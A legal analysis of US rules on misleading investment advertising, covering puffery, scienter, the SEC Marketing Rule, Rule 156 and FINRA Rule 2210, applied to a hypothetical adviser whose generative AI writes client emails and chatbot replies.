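Courts in securities cases often excuse puffery. The Daily Journal reports that in *Lamontagne v. Tesla* the judge treated "super" and "superhuman", applied to self-driving technology, as vague corporate optimism. Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a suit in which a software company had told investors it was winning deals because it had "the most comprehensive platform". The court held that this and the other challenged statements were either forecasts or puffery. Akerman, a law firm writing for defence lawyers, distinguishes puffery from concrete statements that evidence could prove false, such as a stated gain in efficiency.

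The puffery defence is weaker when the speaker knows of contrary facts. Mondaq's *Southern District of New York Denies Motion to Dismiss* summarises a September 2025 ruling against a chip maker, in which the judge refused to treat praise of the company's performance as puffery because investors alleged that executives knew of conflicting internal information. The judge was ruling on allegations, before any proof, but the decision suggests that "Our clients sleep better" would be harder for Northlake to defend because its managers had just seen the portfolio fall by 22%.

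### How much fault each law requires

In a securities fraud case, the government or the investor must usually prove fault as well as a misleading statement, and the degree of fault required depends on the provision. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter, not just negligence, because Section 10(b), which authorises the rule, refers to manipulative and deceptive devices. The Court extended this requirement to suits by the SEC in *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980).

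*Aaron* also interpreted Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers offers and sales of securities. Paragraph (1) forbids schemes "to defraud" and requires scienter. Paragraph (2) forbids obtaining money or property by means of a misleading statement, and its wording does not suggest that intent is necessary. Paragraph (3) forbids conduct that "would operate as a fraud", which refers to the effect on buyers. Courts have since required only negligence under paragraphs (2) and (3). Section 206 of the Advisers Act has similar wording and similar fault requirements. The D.C. Circuit held in *SEC v. Steadman* (1992) that Section 206(4), under which the SEC writes its advertising rules for advisers, does not require scienter.

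| Provision | Fault required | Authority | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | *Hochfelder*, *Aaron* | SEC and investors |
| Securities Act 17(a)(1) | Scienter | *Aaron* | SEC |
| Advisers Act 206(1) | Scienter | *Navellier* | SEC |
| Securities Act 17(a)(2) and (3) | Negligence | *Aaron* | SEC |
| Advisers Act 206(2) | Negligence | *Navellier* | SEC |
| Advisers Act 206(4) | Negligence | *Steadman* | SEC |
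| FTC Act, Section 5 | None, for an order to stop | *POM Wonderful* | FTC |

The table lists the usual plaintiffs. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Aaron* whether investors can sue under Section 17(a), and most appeals courts have since held that they cannot. An investor seeking damages for a misleading advertisement therefore generally has to prove scienter, while the SEC can sue under a provision that requires only negligence.

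The Supreme Court left open in both *Hochfelder* and *Aaron* whether recklessness counts as scienter. The appeals courts accept that it does, but they define it narrowly. The First Circuit excludes even inexcusable negligence and requires "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading investors, which the defendant either knew about or could not have missed because it was so obvious.

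Navellier's firm met this standard. Before licensing AlphaSector, its compliance chief asked F-Squared for records of the trades behind the early returns, and F-Squared refused. In 2011 Louis Navellier, the chief executive and majority owner, wrote to staff, "Any idiot can make up numbers on a spreadsheet!" He told an employee to take his name off as many documents as she could, but the firm kept sending the same claims to clients. The courts ordered the firm and Navellier to give up $22.7 million in profits. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Supreme Court Skips Firm's Challenge to SEC Disgorgement Power* (2025).

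### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so a court must find scienter in its people. This was easy in *Navellier*, where the emails came from the man in charge. It is harder when one employee writes a false statement in good faith and another knows the truth.

In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit judged a company's fault by the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information or wording for it, rather than by the combined knowledge of all its employees. In a separate suit against Omnicare in 2014, the Sixth Circuit also considered senior managers who recklessly disregarded or tolerated a false statement.

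The Seventh Circuit sometimes allows investors to allege corporate scienter without naming the guilty person. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. An announcement that dramatic would have needed approval from officials who knew enough to recognise it as false.

That inference fails if no official saw the announcement. When a generative system writes to clients without review, nobody has made or approved the particular sentence in the ordinary sense, though somebody chose the system, wrote its instructions and decided to send its messages unread. A court could treat that person's state of mind as the company's, but it would then be judging a decision about a process, and the existing tests mostly concern decisions about statements. The law on this point is unsettled. Which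 person or company is legally responsible for the text is a separate question.

### An invented return that nobody reads

Suppose Northlake's system emails clients that the portfolio gained 24% last year. The model made up the number, and no employee looked at the email.

The message is deceptive under the FTC's standard because it makes a false express claim about performance. Negligence is also easy to show, since Northlake could have checked the figure against its own accounts with little effort, and language models are well known to invent numbers. The Advisers Act probably fits better than Section 17(a)(2), which would require the SEC to show that Northlake obtained money or property by means of the false figure. Under Section 206 of the Advisers Act, the SEC need not prove that any client relied on the figure or lost money.

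Northlake might avoid a negligence finding if it had sensible checks and they missed the figure because of a fault it could not reasonably have foreseen, but that would not be a defense under the FTC's standard.

Scienter is much harder to prove. Nobody at Northlake intended to report 24%, or knew that the email did. The SEC would have to argue that letting a language model state investment returns unchecked was reckless. *Navellier* helps the SEC because that firm also published returns it could not support. But its officers had put their doubts about those returns in writing, while Northlake's managers may know only that models sometimes invent figures. It is uncertain whether such general knowledge makes the danger obvious enough for recklessness. The case against Northlake would be far stronger if managers had already seen the system invent a return and had changed nothing.

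### An implication that reviewers miss

Suppose two employees review the Northlake advertisement. They check the 18% against the accounts, find it correct and approve the copy. Neither notices that readers will think clients kept the whole gain.

Their good faith does not matter under the FTC's standard. Under the negligence provisions, the issue is whether a reasonably careful reviewer would have noticed the problem. Such a reviewer would almost certainly have noticed the problem with the fee, because the difference between gross and net returns is basic to the business. Northlake would have a better defence for "Our clients sleep better", particularly if it could show that other experienced reviewers also saw no claim about risk.

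An honest oversight is not scienter. But the employees knew about the fee and the 22% fall, and the First Circuit treats publishing a statement while knowing facts that suggest it is "misleadingly incomplete" as classic evidence of scienter. Northlake would answer that someone can know a fact without realising that omitting it will mislead. The definition of recklessness supports this answer, since it concerns a danger of misleading investors that the defendant knew about or could not have missed. On that view, the sentence about sleep probably involves no scienter. Omitting the fee is a closer case, because a court might not believe that professionals missed something so obvious.

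The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach outside securities law in 2023, when it held that scienter under the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money, depends on what the defendant actually knew and believed. If courts reasoned the same way about advertising, it would help reviewers who honestly missed an implication and hurt those who noticed it and later relied on a lawyer's innocent reading. The False Claims Act has its own definition of knowledge, so this is only an analogy.

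### A known error rate

In the last case, Northlake tests its system and finds that 2% of the messages are misleading. Managers read the result and keep using the system. If it writes 50,000 messages, about 1,000 will mislead. If each client receives twelve a year and the errors are independent, the chance that a client gets at least one misleading message in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

The misleading messages are deceptive under the FTC's standard, even though the other 98% are accurate. Negligence depends on what a careful firm would have done with the test result. Northlake could argue that its employees made more mistakes when they wrote the messages themselves, and that no mass mailing is free of error. That argument might succeed if the remaining errors were small and expensive to find, but it would be weak if managers knew that most of the errors were omitted fees, which a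 simple filter could catch.

This is the strongest of the three cases for scienter, because the managers knew of a danger and accepted it. The nearest comparison is *Aaron*, in which Aaron supervised two salesmen who told investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, was about to sell a new small car. The company's lawyer called him twice to say this was false, and his files showed no such plans. He passed the complaint to one of the salesmen but did nothing else to stop them. The trial judge found scienter. The appeals court did not decide that question because it thought negligence was enough, and the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding it either.

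Aaron knew which claims were false and who was making them, while Northlake's managers know only the error rate. Knowing the rate does not seem enough by itself to make them reckless, or every large mailer would be reckless. A court would probably consider how serious the errors were, how cheaply the firm could have prevented them, and whether they tended to favour the firm, since errors that repeatedly overstate returns look more like a choice than random ones do. If only the engineers had seen the test result, a court following the Fifth Circuit's approach might not count their knowledge at all, unless they had supplied information or wording for the messages.

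A firm that never tests is still exposed to a negligence claim, even though it has no report for the SEC to find. If the danger is obvious, avoiding the test may itself be evidence of recklessness. A firm that does test needs to act on the result, including for messages it has already sent. According to Jacobs, hiding later information that shows an earlier statement to be misleading is a separate violation. He found the duty to correct clearest for accountants and less certain for companies that issue securities. Northlake has a further reason to write to the people it misled, because an adviser owes its clients full disclosure.

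## Misleading implication under the SEC's Marketing Rule

The SEC regulates investment advisers' advertising under Rule 206(4)-1, the Marketing Rule, which replaced a 1961 advertising rule and a 1979 rule on paid referrals. Advisers have had to comply with it since November 2022. It is the most direct law on the subject for a firm like Northlake because it expressly bans misleading implications and sets detailed conditions for advertising investment returns.

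### What counts as an advertisement

The rule covers two kinds of communication. The first is any direct or indirect communication that offers an adviser's securities services to prospective clients or new services to existing clients. This includes offers to investors in the adviser's private funds, which are mostly open to institutions and wealthy people. The second is a testimonial or endorsement that the adviser pays for, even if it is given in a private conversation.

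The SEC explains in its release adopting the rule that the definition of an advertisement excludes ordinary reports to existing clients, as well as general education and market commentary. But if a market article ends by describing how the adviser can help readers invest, that ending is an advertisement.

Three exclusions from the first category matter for AI-written text:

- **One-to-one messages.** A message to a single person or household is generally not an advertisement. Bulk emails and "algorithm-based messages" that reach many investors do not qualify, even if each is addressed to one person. Adding a name to a template does not help either. If an adviser puts the same table of returns into many otherwise individual letters, the table is an advertisement.
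- **Extemporaneous, live, oral remarks.** An unscripted answer at a seminar or in a webcast is exempt. A prepared speech is not, and neither are the slides.
- **Required documents.** Information that an adviser provides to satisfy a legal disclosure duty is exempt, but sales talk added to the same document is not.

Some commenters wanted the rule to apply only to communications with more than 10 or more than 25 recipients. The SEC refused, partly because advisers might keep their mailings just below the limit. Fifty thousand tailored emails offering the Northlake portfolio would therefore almost certainly count as advertising, no matter how much their wording varied.

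An adviser is also responsible for third-party material that it helps prepare or later endorses. The SEC treats third-party content that an adviser puts into its own advertisement as the adviser's own. Northlake could not avoid the rule by pointing out that another company's model generated the copy.

### The seven general prohibitions

Seven prohibitions apply to every advertisement. The examples in this table come from the SEC's release.

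| An advertisement may not | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Contain an untrue statement of material fact, or a half-truth | An adviser reports a positive year but not that a comparable index did much better |
| State a material fact that the adviser has no reasonable basis to believe it can substantiate | An adviser cannot show that all its managers hold the certification it advertises |
| Include information reasonably likely to cause a false or misleading implication or inference about a material fact relating to the adviser | An adviser boasts of its long-standing clients when most clients leave |
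| Discuss benefits without fair and balanced treatment of the material risks and limitations | A web page shows past profits and leaves all the risks to a linked page |
| Refer to specific investment advice in a way that is not fair and balanced | Case studies cover only the profitable investments |
| Present performance in a way that is not fair and balanced | An adviser advertises an unrepresentative two-month period |
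| Mislead materially in any other way | The disclosures are accurate but in an unreadable font |

The prohibitions overlap, and some commenters wanted the SEC to rely on the general ban on fraud instead. The agency kept the prohibitions because they give advisers clearer notice of which practices are likely to mislead. How they apply depends on the audience, since retail investors may need an explanation that a pension fund's staff would not.

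### True statements with false implications

The third prohibition is the closest securities law comes to the FTC's doctrine of implied claims. The SEC says it covers a series of statements that are each literally true but together are likely to mislead.

In one of the SEC's examples, an adviser states accurately that more than a hundred clients have stayed for over ten years. This may mislead if the adviser has high client turnover. If it took on 1,000 clients more than a decade ago and 110 remain, the statement is true even though 89% of those clients left.

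In another example, an adviser with two clients says that all its clients have made a profit. Readers may infer that they would probably profit too. But if each client had an even chance of making money and the results were independent, both would profit a quarter of the time by luck alone. Two clients in the same strategy usually make or lose money together, so their success is even weaker evidence.

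One commenter asked the SEC to drop the prohibition on misleading implications because it is hard to establish what an advertisement implies. The SEC kept it but narrowed the wording. The proposed reasonableness test applied only to the inferences readers draw. It now also applies to implications, so a strained reading should not be enough to violate the rule. The SEC did not say what share of readers must draw the false conclusion, whereas a significant minority is enough under the FTC's test.

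The implication must also concern a material fact "relating to the investment adviser". An advertisement implying that share prices always recover within a year might not meet this requirement, because the claim is about markets, not the adviser. The ban on half-truths or the final catch-all would probably cover it.

A general disclaimer is not enough to cure a misleading implication. The SEC rejects the statement that results "may not be typical of all investors" as a fix for an unrepresentative testimonial. It suggests instead saying that the testimonial is not representative and linking to all the testimonials or to a representative sample. This gives readers the missing evidence, as the better corrections do in FTC cases.

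### Proof on demand and balanced risk

The SEC first proposed to ban every unsubstantiated material claim. After advisers objected that they would have to build a file of evidence for each advertisement, the SEC limited the ban to material statements of fact, which include claims about performance but not clear opinions. An adviser must have a reasonable basis for believing that it can substantiate such a statement if the SEC asks. If the adviser cannot do so when asked, the SEC will presume that it had no reasonable basis.

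This is slightly more lenient than the FTC's approach, under which the advertiser must already hold the evidence when it publishes. The SEC's version depends on what the adviser had reason to believe, which is hard to apply to text that nobody at the firm reads. If a chatbot tells fifty visitors that every Northlake manager is a chartered analyst, no one at the firm has formed any belief about that sentence. Northlake might argue that it reasonably trusted a system restricted to verified facts. Without a restriction like that, it is hard to see what its reasonable basis would be.

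The SEC originally proposed that advisers discuss risks "clearly and prominently", but decided that this might produce long boilerplate that investors would skip. The final rule instead requires fair and balanced treatment of the material risks connected with the benefits in the advertisement. An adviser may link to further detail, but each page has to be balanced on its own. An AI-generated advertisement with only a description of benefits followed by "see important disclosures" would not meet this standard.

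### Gross returns, net returns and time periods

If an advertisement shows a return before fees (gross), it must also show the return after fees (net). The net figure must be at least as prominent, cover the same period, use the same calculation method, and appear in a format that makes the two easy to compare. An adviser may show the net figure alone.

The adviser can calculate the net return from the fees clients actually paid or, in some circumstances, from a model fee. The choice matters if new clients will pay more than earlier clients did. If Northlake's early clients had paid 0.5% instead of 1.5%, their net gain would have been 1.18 × 0.995 − 1, or 17.4%, while a new client paying 1.5% would have kept 16.2% from the same investments.

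Alston & Bird (2026) reports that in January 2026 the SEC's staff reminded advisers to use a model fee when the expected fee is higher than the actual fee, so as not to mislead investors, but did not require one in every case. InvestmentNews' *SEC drops new marketing rule guidance for testimonials, net-performance modeling* (2026) describes the guidance as giving advisers more flexibility. An adviser that uses the lower actual fee would still have to make sure the result does not mislead its audience.

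An earlier set of answers, from March 2025, eased the treatment of extracts, which are the results of one investment or a group of investments within a portfolio. Staff had said in January 2023 that an adviser showing an extract's gross return must also show its net return, which is awkward because clients pay fees on the whole portfolio. Under the 2025 answer, an adviser can show an extract's gross return alone if, among other conditions, it presents the whole portfolio's gross and net returns at least as prominently. Ontra's *New FAQs significantly impact SEC Marketing Rule compliance* describes such answers as practical guidance from staff that the commissioners neither approve nor disapprove.

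Advertisements must also give returns for one, five and ten years, with equal prominence. If the portfolio is younger than one of these periods, the advertisement must give the return over the portfolio's whole life instead, so a seven-year-old portfolio needs figures for one, five and seven years. The periods must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end, and sometimes they must end later. For example, if a portfolio has fallen sharply since December and newer quarterly figures are available, the December figures could mislead. Private funds are exempt from the fixed periods but not from the general prohibitions.

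The rule also limits which portfolio results an adviser can show. An adviser that advertises the results of portfolios similar to the one on offer may leave some out only if doing so does not make the results materially better. An adviser that shows the results of only part of a portfolio must provide the whole portfolio's results or offer to provide them promptly.

### Hypothetical performance

Hypothetical performance includes model portfolios, back-tests, targets and projections. The SEC regards it as especially likely to mislead because no investor's money was at risk and because an adviser can keep adjusting a strategy until its past results look good.

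Suppose an adviser back-tests 1,000 independent strategies, none of which has any merit. Each strategy's yearly return differs from the market's by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the 1,000 will beat the market by about 32 points on average. An advertisement could report this result accurately and still give readers a false idea of the adviser's skill.

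An adviser may advertise hypothetical performance on three conditions:

1. It adopts and implements policies reasonably designed to ensure that the figures are relevant to the likely financial situation and investment objectives of the intended audience.
2. It gives that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the figures.
3. It gives enough information to understand the risks and limitations of relying on them. For investors in private funds, an offer to provide this promptly is enough.

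The SEC intends hypothetical performance for investors with the expertise and resources to analyse it, and believes that advisers generally could not include it in advertisements to a mass audience. A back-test on a public website is therefore difficult to justify, even with a page of caveats. If a generative system adds "this could grow to $50,000 in ten years" to a client email, it has produced a projection, which a reviewer checking only past returns might miss.

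An adviser does not have to meet the three conditions for an interactive analysis tool, in which a client enters personal details and the software simulates possible outcomes. The adviser must instead describe the tool's method and limits, explain that results can vary, disclose how the tool selects investments and whether it favours any, and state that the outcomes are hypothetical. FINRA's rules cover projections in broker-dealers' communications.

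### Testimonials and ratings

The old rule barred advisers from using testimonials. The Marketing Rule allows them if the advertisement clearly states whether the speaker is a current client, whether the adviser paid for the statement and whether the speaker has a material conflict of interest. The adviser must also disclose the main terms of any payment and have a reasonable basis for believing that the testimonial complies with the rule. Payments above a small threshold generally require a written agreement, and the rule bars advisers from paying certain people with disciplinary records. Mayer Brown's *SEC Staff Publishes New Marketing Rule FAQs* (2026) describes a second staff answer from January 2026, on disqualifications that arise from self-regulatory organisations' orders. InvestmentNews reports that, under specific conditions, the staff will not object to some paid testimonials from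 people subject to such orders.

Third-party ratings have separate conditions. The adviser must look into how the rating organisation designed its survey, and disclose the rating's date, the period it covers, who produced it and whether the adviser paid.

A firm can also mislead by being selective with genuine comments. The SEC will attribute public comments on an adviser's web page to the adviser if the adviser deletes negative comments or prioritises favourable ones. A generative system that summarises client reviews could have the same effect by leaving out complaints. If the system invents a satisfied client, the testimonial is untrue, and no disclosure about payment would cure it.

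### Funds and Rule 156

The Marketing Rule does not apply to advertisements for registered funds, such as mutual funds and most exchange-traded funds. If Northlake sold its portfolio as a mutual fund, the relevant SEC rule would be Rule 156, which explains when a fund's sales literature is misleading under the general anti-fraud provisions. Rule 156 covers material that anyone uses to sell the fund's shares.

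Rule 156 lists factors to consider instead of fixed prohibitions. A statement can mislead because of its context or because it lacks a needed explanation. The factors include portrayals of past performance that imply the gains will recur, discussions of benefits that do not give equal prominence to the risks, and exaggerated or unsubstantiated claims about management skill. In 2022 the SEC added a factor for portrayals of fees and costs that omit the facts needed to understand them.

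Several of Northlake's implied claims would therefore be a problem in either kind of advertisement. The 18% figure could imply future gains of the same size, and the "AI" in the name could exaggerate AI's role in how the managers choose investments. Other SEC rules set out how a fund must calculate and present its returns.

### Whether a chatbot's reply is an advertisement

Suppose a visitor asks the chatbot on Northlake's website whether the AI Portfolio would suit a retired teacher, and the chatbot recommends it. The reply offers Northlake's services to a prospective client, so whether it is an advertisement depends on the exclusions.

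The exclusion for live speech does not cover typed replies. Commenters asked the SEC to extend it to text messages and chat, but the agency declined. It had excluded live speech because a speaker often has no time to reflect and edit. Voice assistants are a harder case because their answers are oral and unscripted, but that reason seems not to apply to them. The software composes the words before speaking them, and the firm can place an automatic check between the two steps.

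The one-to-one exclusion is more promising for Northlake. Each chatbot reply goes to only one person, and the SEC wanted advisers to be able to answer prospective clients' questions without analysing every message under the rule. But the SEC also wanted the rule to cover algorithm-based messages that only look personal. If the chatbot gives every visitor the same stored paragraph about returns, that paragraph is an advertisement.

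It is less clear what happens when the model writes each reply from scratch. A thousand visitors may each read the same claim in different words. The SEC could argue that these replies are one message with trivial variations, like a template with the names filled in. Northlake would answer that each reply addressed one person's question. The SEC's argument looks stronger if Northlake instructed the chatbot to make the claim, and weaker if the claim arose only from an unusual conversation.

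A one-to-one message that offers advisory services and includes hypothetical performance is an advertisement unless the investor asked for that information without prompting or is a private fund investor. If a visitor asks on her own initiative what the portfolio might earn, the projection in the reply falls outside the rule, but if the chatbot first offers to show her, it has solicited the request and the three conditions apply. The order of the messages could therefore determine whether the rule covers the projection, unless the chatbot qualifies as an interactive analysis tool.

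A reply outside the definition can still break the law, because Section 206 covers all of an adviser's dealings with clients and prospective clients. An advertisement that states the 18% without the net figure breaks the rule whether or not anyone is misled, but for a one-to-one reply the SEC would have to show that the missing fee made the statement misleading and that Northlake was at least negligent.

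Brian Daly has raised some of these issues as director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management. In his *Remarks To The American Bar Association's Federal Regulation Of Securities Committee* (2025), he imagined pairing a mutual fund's hundreds of pages of documents with an AI agent that answers investors' questions. He left open whether the agent's output is marketing material, whether it is investment advice, when the agent itself would need to register, and who is liable for bad advice.

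He returned to the idea in February 2026. Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) records that he again asked whether such a model would count as marketing and require registration, and also asked how the SEC would supervise it. He described firms' adoption of AI as "uneven and often tentative", and said the most common reason was fear of enforcement or litigation. According to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026), he announced no new rules but invited firms to propose pilot programmes or request no-action letters. In a no-action letter, staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if a firm acts as it has described.

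Existing law answers part of Daly's first question. His example is a mutual fund, so an agent that discusses only that fund would be subject to the rules on fund advertising, not the Marketing Rule. The agent's reply also does not become a legally required document just because the model was trained on one. A summary that gives a fund's past gains and leaves out its main risk could mislead even if the prospectus describes that risk in full.

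In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that dealt more closely with the technology. It would have required advisers and broker-dealers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in the predictive tools they use with investors, such as software that steers clients towards products that are more profitable for the firm. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the division's director has told advisers not to wait for a replacement. If that is right, one will probably not come soon.

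### Review before use, and records afterwards

The SEC originally proposed requiring advisers to have a designated employee review and approve most advertisements before use. It thought this would reduce violations and leave a record for examiners. The final rule omits the requirement.

Many advisers had opposed it, arguing that it would burden small firms most, delay messages to clients when markets were volatile, and duplicate an existing duty to adopt compliance policies. The SEC accepted that advisers could tailor their own procedures, but said these should include "objective and testable means" of preventing violations. Its suggestions include reviewing advertisements before use, approving templates, checking a sample according to risk, and training staff.

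Requiring prior approval of every reply would make a live chatbot close to impossible to run. The proposal had exceptions, but commenters argued that advisers would have had to screen every message to see whether an exception applied. But sampling works poorly for rare errors. If 0.1% of Northlake's 50,000 emails are misleading, 50 clients receive a misleading email. A reviewer who reads 100 emails at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). The case for prior review therefore looks strongest for fixed copy, such as brochures and templates, because one review covers the text every recipient will see.

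Advisers must keep a copy of every written advertisement for at least five years. The previous rule required this only for advertisements sent to ten or more people. An email archive is acceptable if the adviser can produce the records promptly. The adviser must also keep the documents that support any performance figure and, for hypothetical performance, a record of the intended audience. A firm that sends 50,000 different AI-generated emails would be unwise to save only the prompt, because each version clients received may itself be an advertisement.

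### Enforcement

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in August 2023, against Titan Global Capital Management, which had advertised annualised returns of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that the strategy's results over its first three weeks would continue for a year. A gain of 21.2% every three weeks would compound to about 2,700% over a year (1.212^(52/3) − 1 ≈ 27). Titan agreed to pay just over $1 million.

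The SEC then brought cases in groups, mostly over hypothetical performance on public websites:

| Date | Advisers | Main charges | Combined penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 9 | Hypothetical performance without the required policies | $850,000 |
| April 2024 | 5 | The same, with further violations by one firm | $200,000 |
| September 2024 | 9 | Untrue or unsubstantiated claims; testimonials, endorsements and ratings without required disclosures | $1,240,000 |

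The average penalty in these three groups was about $100,000, a modest sum for a large adviser. Most of the violations were easy to prove. An examiner can check whether a website shows a back-test and ask for the firm's policy on it, without deciding what a reader would infer. The SEC also used the rule in its 2024 cases against Delphia and Global Predictions over their claims about AI.

More recent signs are mixed. In December 2025 the agency's examinations staff published a risk alert, a notice of common failings, on advisers' use of testimonials, endorsements and third-party ratings. In July, *By creating a new AI and exams position* (Nicodemus, 2026) suggested that the new position might mean tougher enforcement of the Marketing Rule. InvestmentNews reported that 85% of firms in the 2026 industry survey called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points in a year.

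Overall enforcement has nevertheless declined. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 SEC actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, with about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, both lower than before. The firm warns against treating the decline as a sign of lower risk, because the agency's leaders say they do not measure success by such totals and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities. Most advisers who publish a misleading line are probably still more likely to face an examiner's demand to correct it than an enforcement action.

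### The Northlake advertisement under the rule

The advertisement offers a portfolio to the public, so it is plainly within the definition. Its three sentences raise different problems.

The name in **"Meet the Northlake AI Portfolio"** implies that AI helps choose the investments. This implication is false because the sentiment score has never changed a trade. It concerns a material fact relating to the adviser, so the third prohibition applies. Northlake could not defend the name by showing that it does buy an AI product.

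**"It draws on millions of data points and gained 18% last year."** Northlake could perhaps substantiate the "millions of data points" in a narrow sense, if the company that sells the score analyses millions of documents. But "draws on" suggests that the data affect the portfolio, and proving that the data exist would not correct that implication.

Showing the 18% gross return without the 16.2% net return breaks the rule, regardless of what the figure implies. The rule also requires returns for fixed periods, so if the portfolio is three years old, Northlake must show its three-year return as prominently as the one-year return.

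Whether Northlake may leave out the other four portfolios is less clear. The SEC does not treat the portfolio being sold as a "related" portfolio, so the condition about including all similar portfolios does not automatically apply when Northlake advertises that portfolio's results. The sixth prohibition still requires a fair and balanced presentation. Leaving out the other four is probably fair if they hold bonds, but if they are close variants of the same strategy, the advertisement presents the luckiest of five attempts as if it were the only one.

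**"Our clients sleep better."** This is not a testimonial, because the speaker is Northlake, not a client. Northlake would call it opinion or puffery, which it would not have to substantiate. But that defence would not settle whether the sentence violates the fourth prohibition, which bars advertisements from discussing a benefit without its associated risks. Peace of mind is the benefit here, and the 22% fall is the most relevant risk. The SEC could therefore challenge the sentence without a survey showing that readers took it to mean "low risk", but it would still have to persuade a court that a vague remark about sleep describes a benefit of the service.

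## Fair and balanced communication under FINRA Rule 2210

FINRA's Rule 2210 sets content standards for everything broker-dealers write to investors, even an email to a single customer, whereas an adviser's private reply to one person can fall outside the Marketing Rule. Under Rule 2210, the audience determines whether a supervisor must approve the text before anyone receives it. Generative AI has made that approval hard to carry out, and in July 2026 FINRA proposed to relax the requirement.

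### Three classes of communication

Rule 2210 sorts written communications, including electronic ones, by who receives them. The table gives the definitions from the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) and the check each class needs before use.

| Class | Audience | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | A principal must approve it, with some exceptions |
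| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | The firm sets its own review procedures |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm sets its own review procedures |

Institutional investors include banks, insurance companies and anyone with at least $50 million in assets. All other investors are retail, even a surgeon with $5 million to invest. The count of retail investors includes those to whom the firm merely makes a text available, so a promotion on a public website is normally a retail communication from the start.

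### What the content standards require

The same content standards apply to all three classes. A communication must be fair and balanced and give readers a sound basis for evaluating the facts about a security or service. Under the half-truth principle, a firm may not leave out a material fact or qualification if the omission would make the communication misleading in context. It also may not make any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" statement or claim. "You will retire comfortably" is promissory because it promises a result. A separate paragraph bars firms from predicting performance or implying that past performance will recur.

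Rule 2210's ban on false or misleading statements does not depend on what the firm knew. A second ban, on circulating material, applies only if the firm knows or has reason to know that the material contains an untrue statement of material fact. So if a broker-dealer's generative system invents a 24% return and emails it to a customer, the firm has probably broken the first ban even if no employee saw the figure.

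FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), known as Notice 24-09, created no new duties but reminds firms that the content standards apply equally to text from a person and text from a technology tool. The standards apply whether the firm built the tool or bought it, and they cover AI features embedded in another company's product, such as sentence suggestions in an email program. Employees may use these features without thinking of them as AI.

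### Approval, filing and supervision

A principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The relevant exceptions are posts on an interactive online forum and communications that neither make a financial or investment recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm can review a sample of these afterwards, as it may with correspondence.

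Some retail communications must also go to FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department, whose staff check them against the standards:

- **New members** must file widely distributed material, such as public web pages, at least 10 days before use during their first year.
- **Fund advertisements with the firm's own performance rankings or comparisons** must reach FINRA at least 10 business days before use. The firm has to hold them back until it has made any changes FINRA requires. Material on security futures follows the same procedure.
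- **Other specified material**, including most promotions of registered funds, must reach FINRA within 10 business days after first use.

Firms can use many other retail communications without filing them, though FINRA may ask to see them in a spot check.

These steps rest on Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. A firm has to supervise the AI it uses to review communications as well as the AI it uses to write them. If it uses generative AI to review employees' emails, for example, FINRA expects its procedures to address the model's reliability and accuracy, data privacy, and model risk management.

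FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. If a reviewer finds that a chatbot has been leaving out fees, the version record helps the firm identify earlier conversations with the same fault. The report also suggests tracking AI agents' actions and restricting what they can do. FINRA presents these measures as considerations, not requirements, but a firm that had taken none of them would find it harder to defend its system as reasonable.

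### One chatbot, three classes

In May 2024, FINRA published guidance on chatbots in its advertising FAQ. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* (2026) restates that a chatbot's messages can be correspondence, institutional communications or retail communications, depending on their nature.

Rule 2210 treats a broker-dealer's chatbot messages differently depending on their audience and content. An explanation of a bond fund to the manager of a large pension plan is an institutional communication. A reply written for one customer about her own holdings is correspondence. A stored paragraph promoting the fund, shown to every visitor who asks about bonds, is a retail communication and needs a principal's approval. An answer giving the firm's opening hours may reach thousands of people, but it needs no prior approval because it promotes nothing.

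The firm often cannot know in advance whether a message will count as a retail communication. If one new customer a day asks about bonds, the stored paragraph reaches its 26th reader within the 30-day window and becomes a retail communication, which a principal should have approved before the first customer saw it. The firm can easily avoid this problem with stored text by having a principal approve the paragraph when an employee writes it.

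Text that the model composes for each customer is harder to classify under the rule. If 26 customers ask about the bond fund and receive much the same answer in different words, the firm may have sent one retail communication or 26 pieces of correspondence. Neither notice explains how similar the answers must be to count as one. The Marketing Rule raises a similar problem, but the consequence is more awkward under Rule 2210 because a principal cannot approve text before the model writes it. A cautious firm would limit its chatbot to approved text when discussing products.

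### When outsiders write the copy

Well before they had chatbots, firms published promotional text that no supervisor had read. In March 2024, FINRA fined M1 Finance, an online broker-dealer, $850,000 over posts by social media influencers it paid to bring in customers. One influencer said that customers could repay a margin loan, which is money borrowed against their investments, at any time and with no set period. In fact, if the investments lost value, M1 could demand more money or sell them. No principal at M1 had approved the influencers' posts, and the firm had not kept copies of them. M1 settled without admitting or denying the findings.

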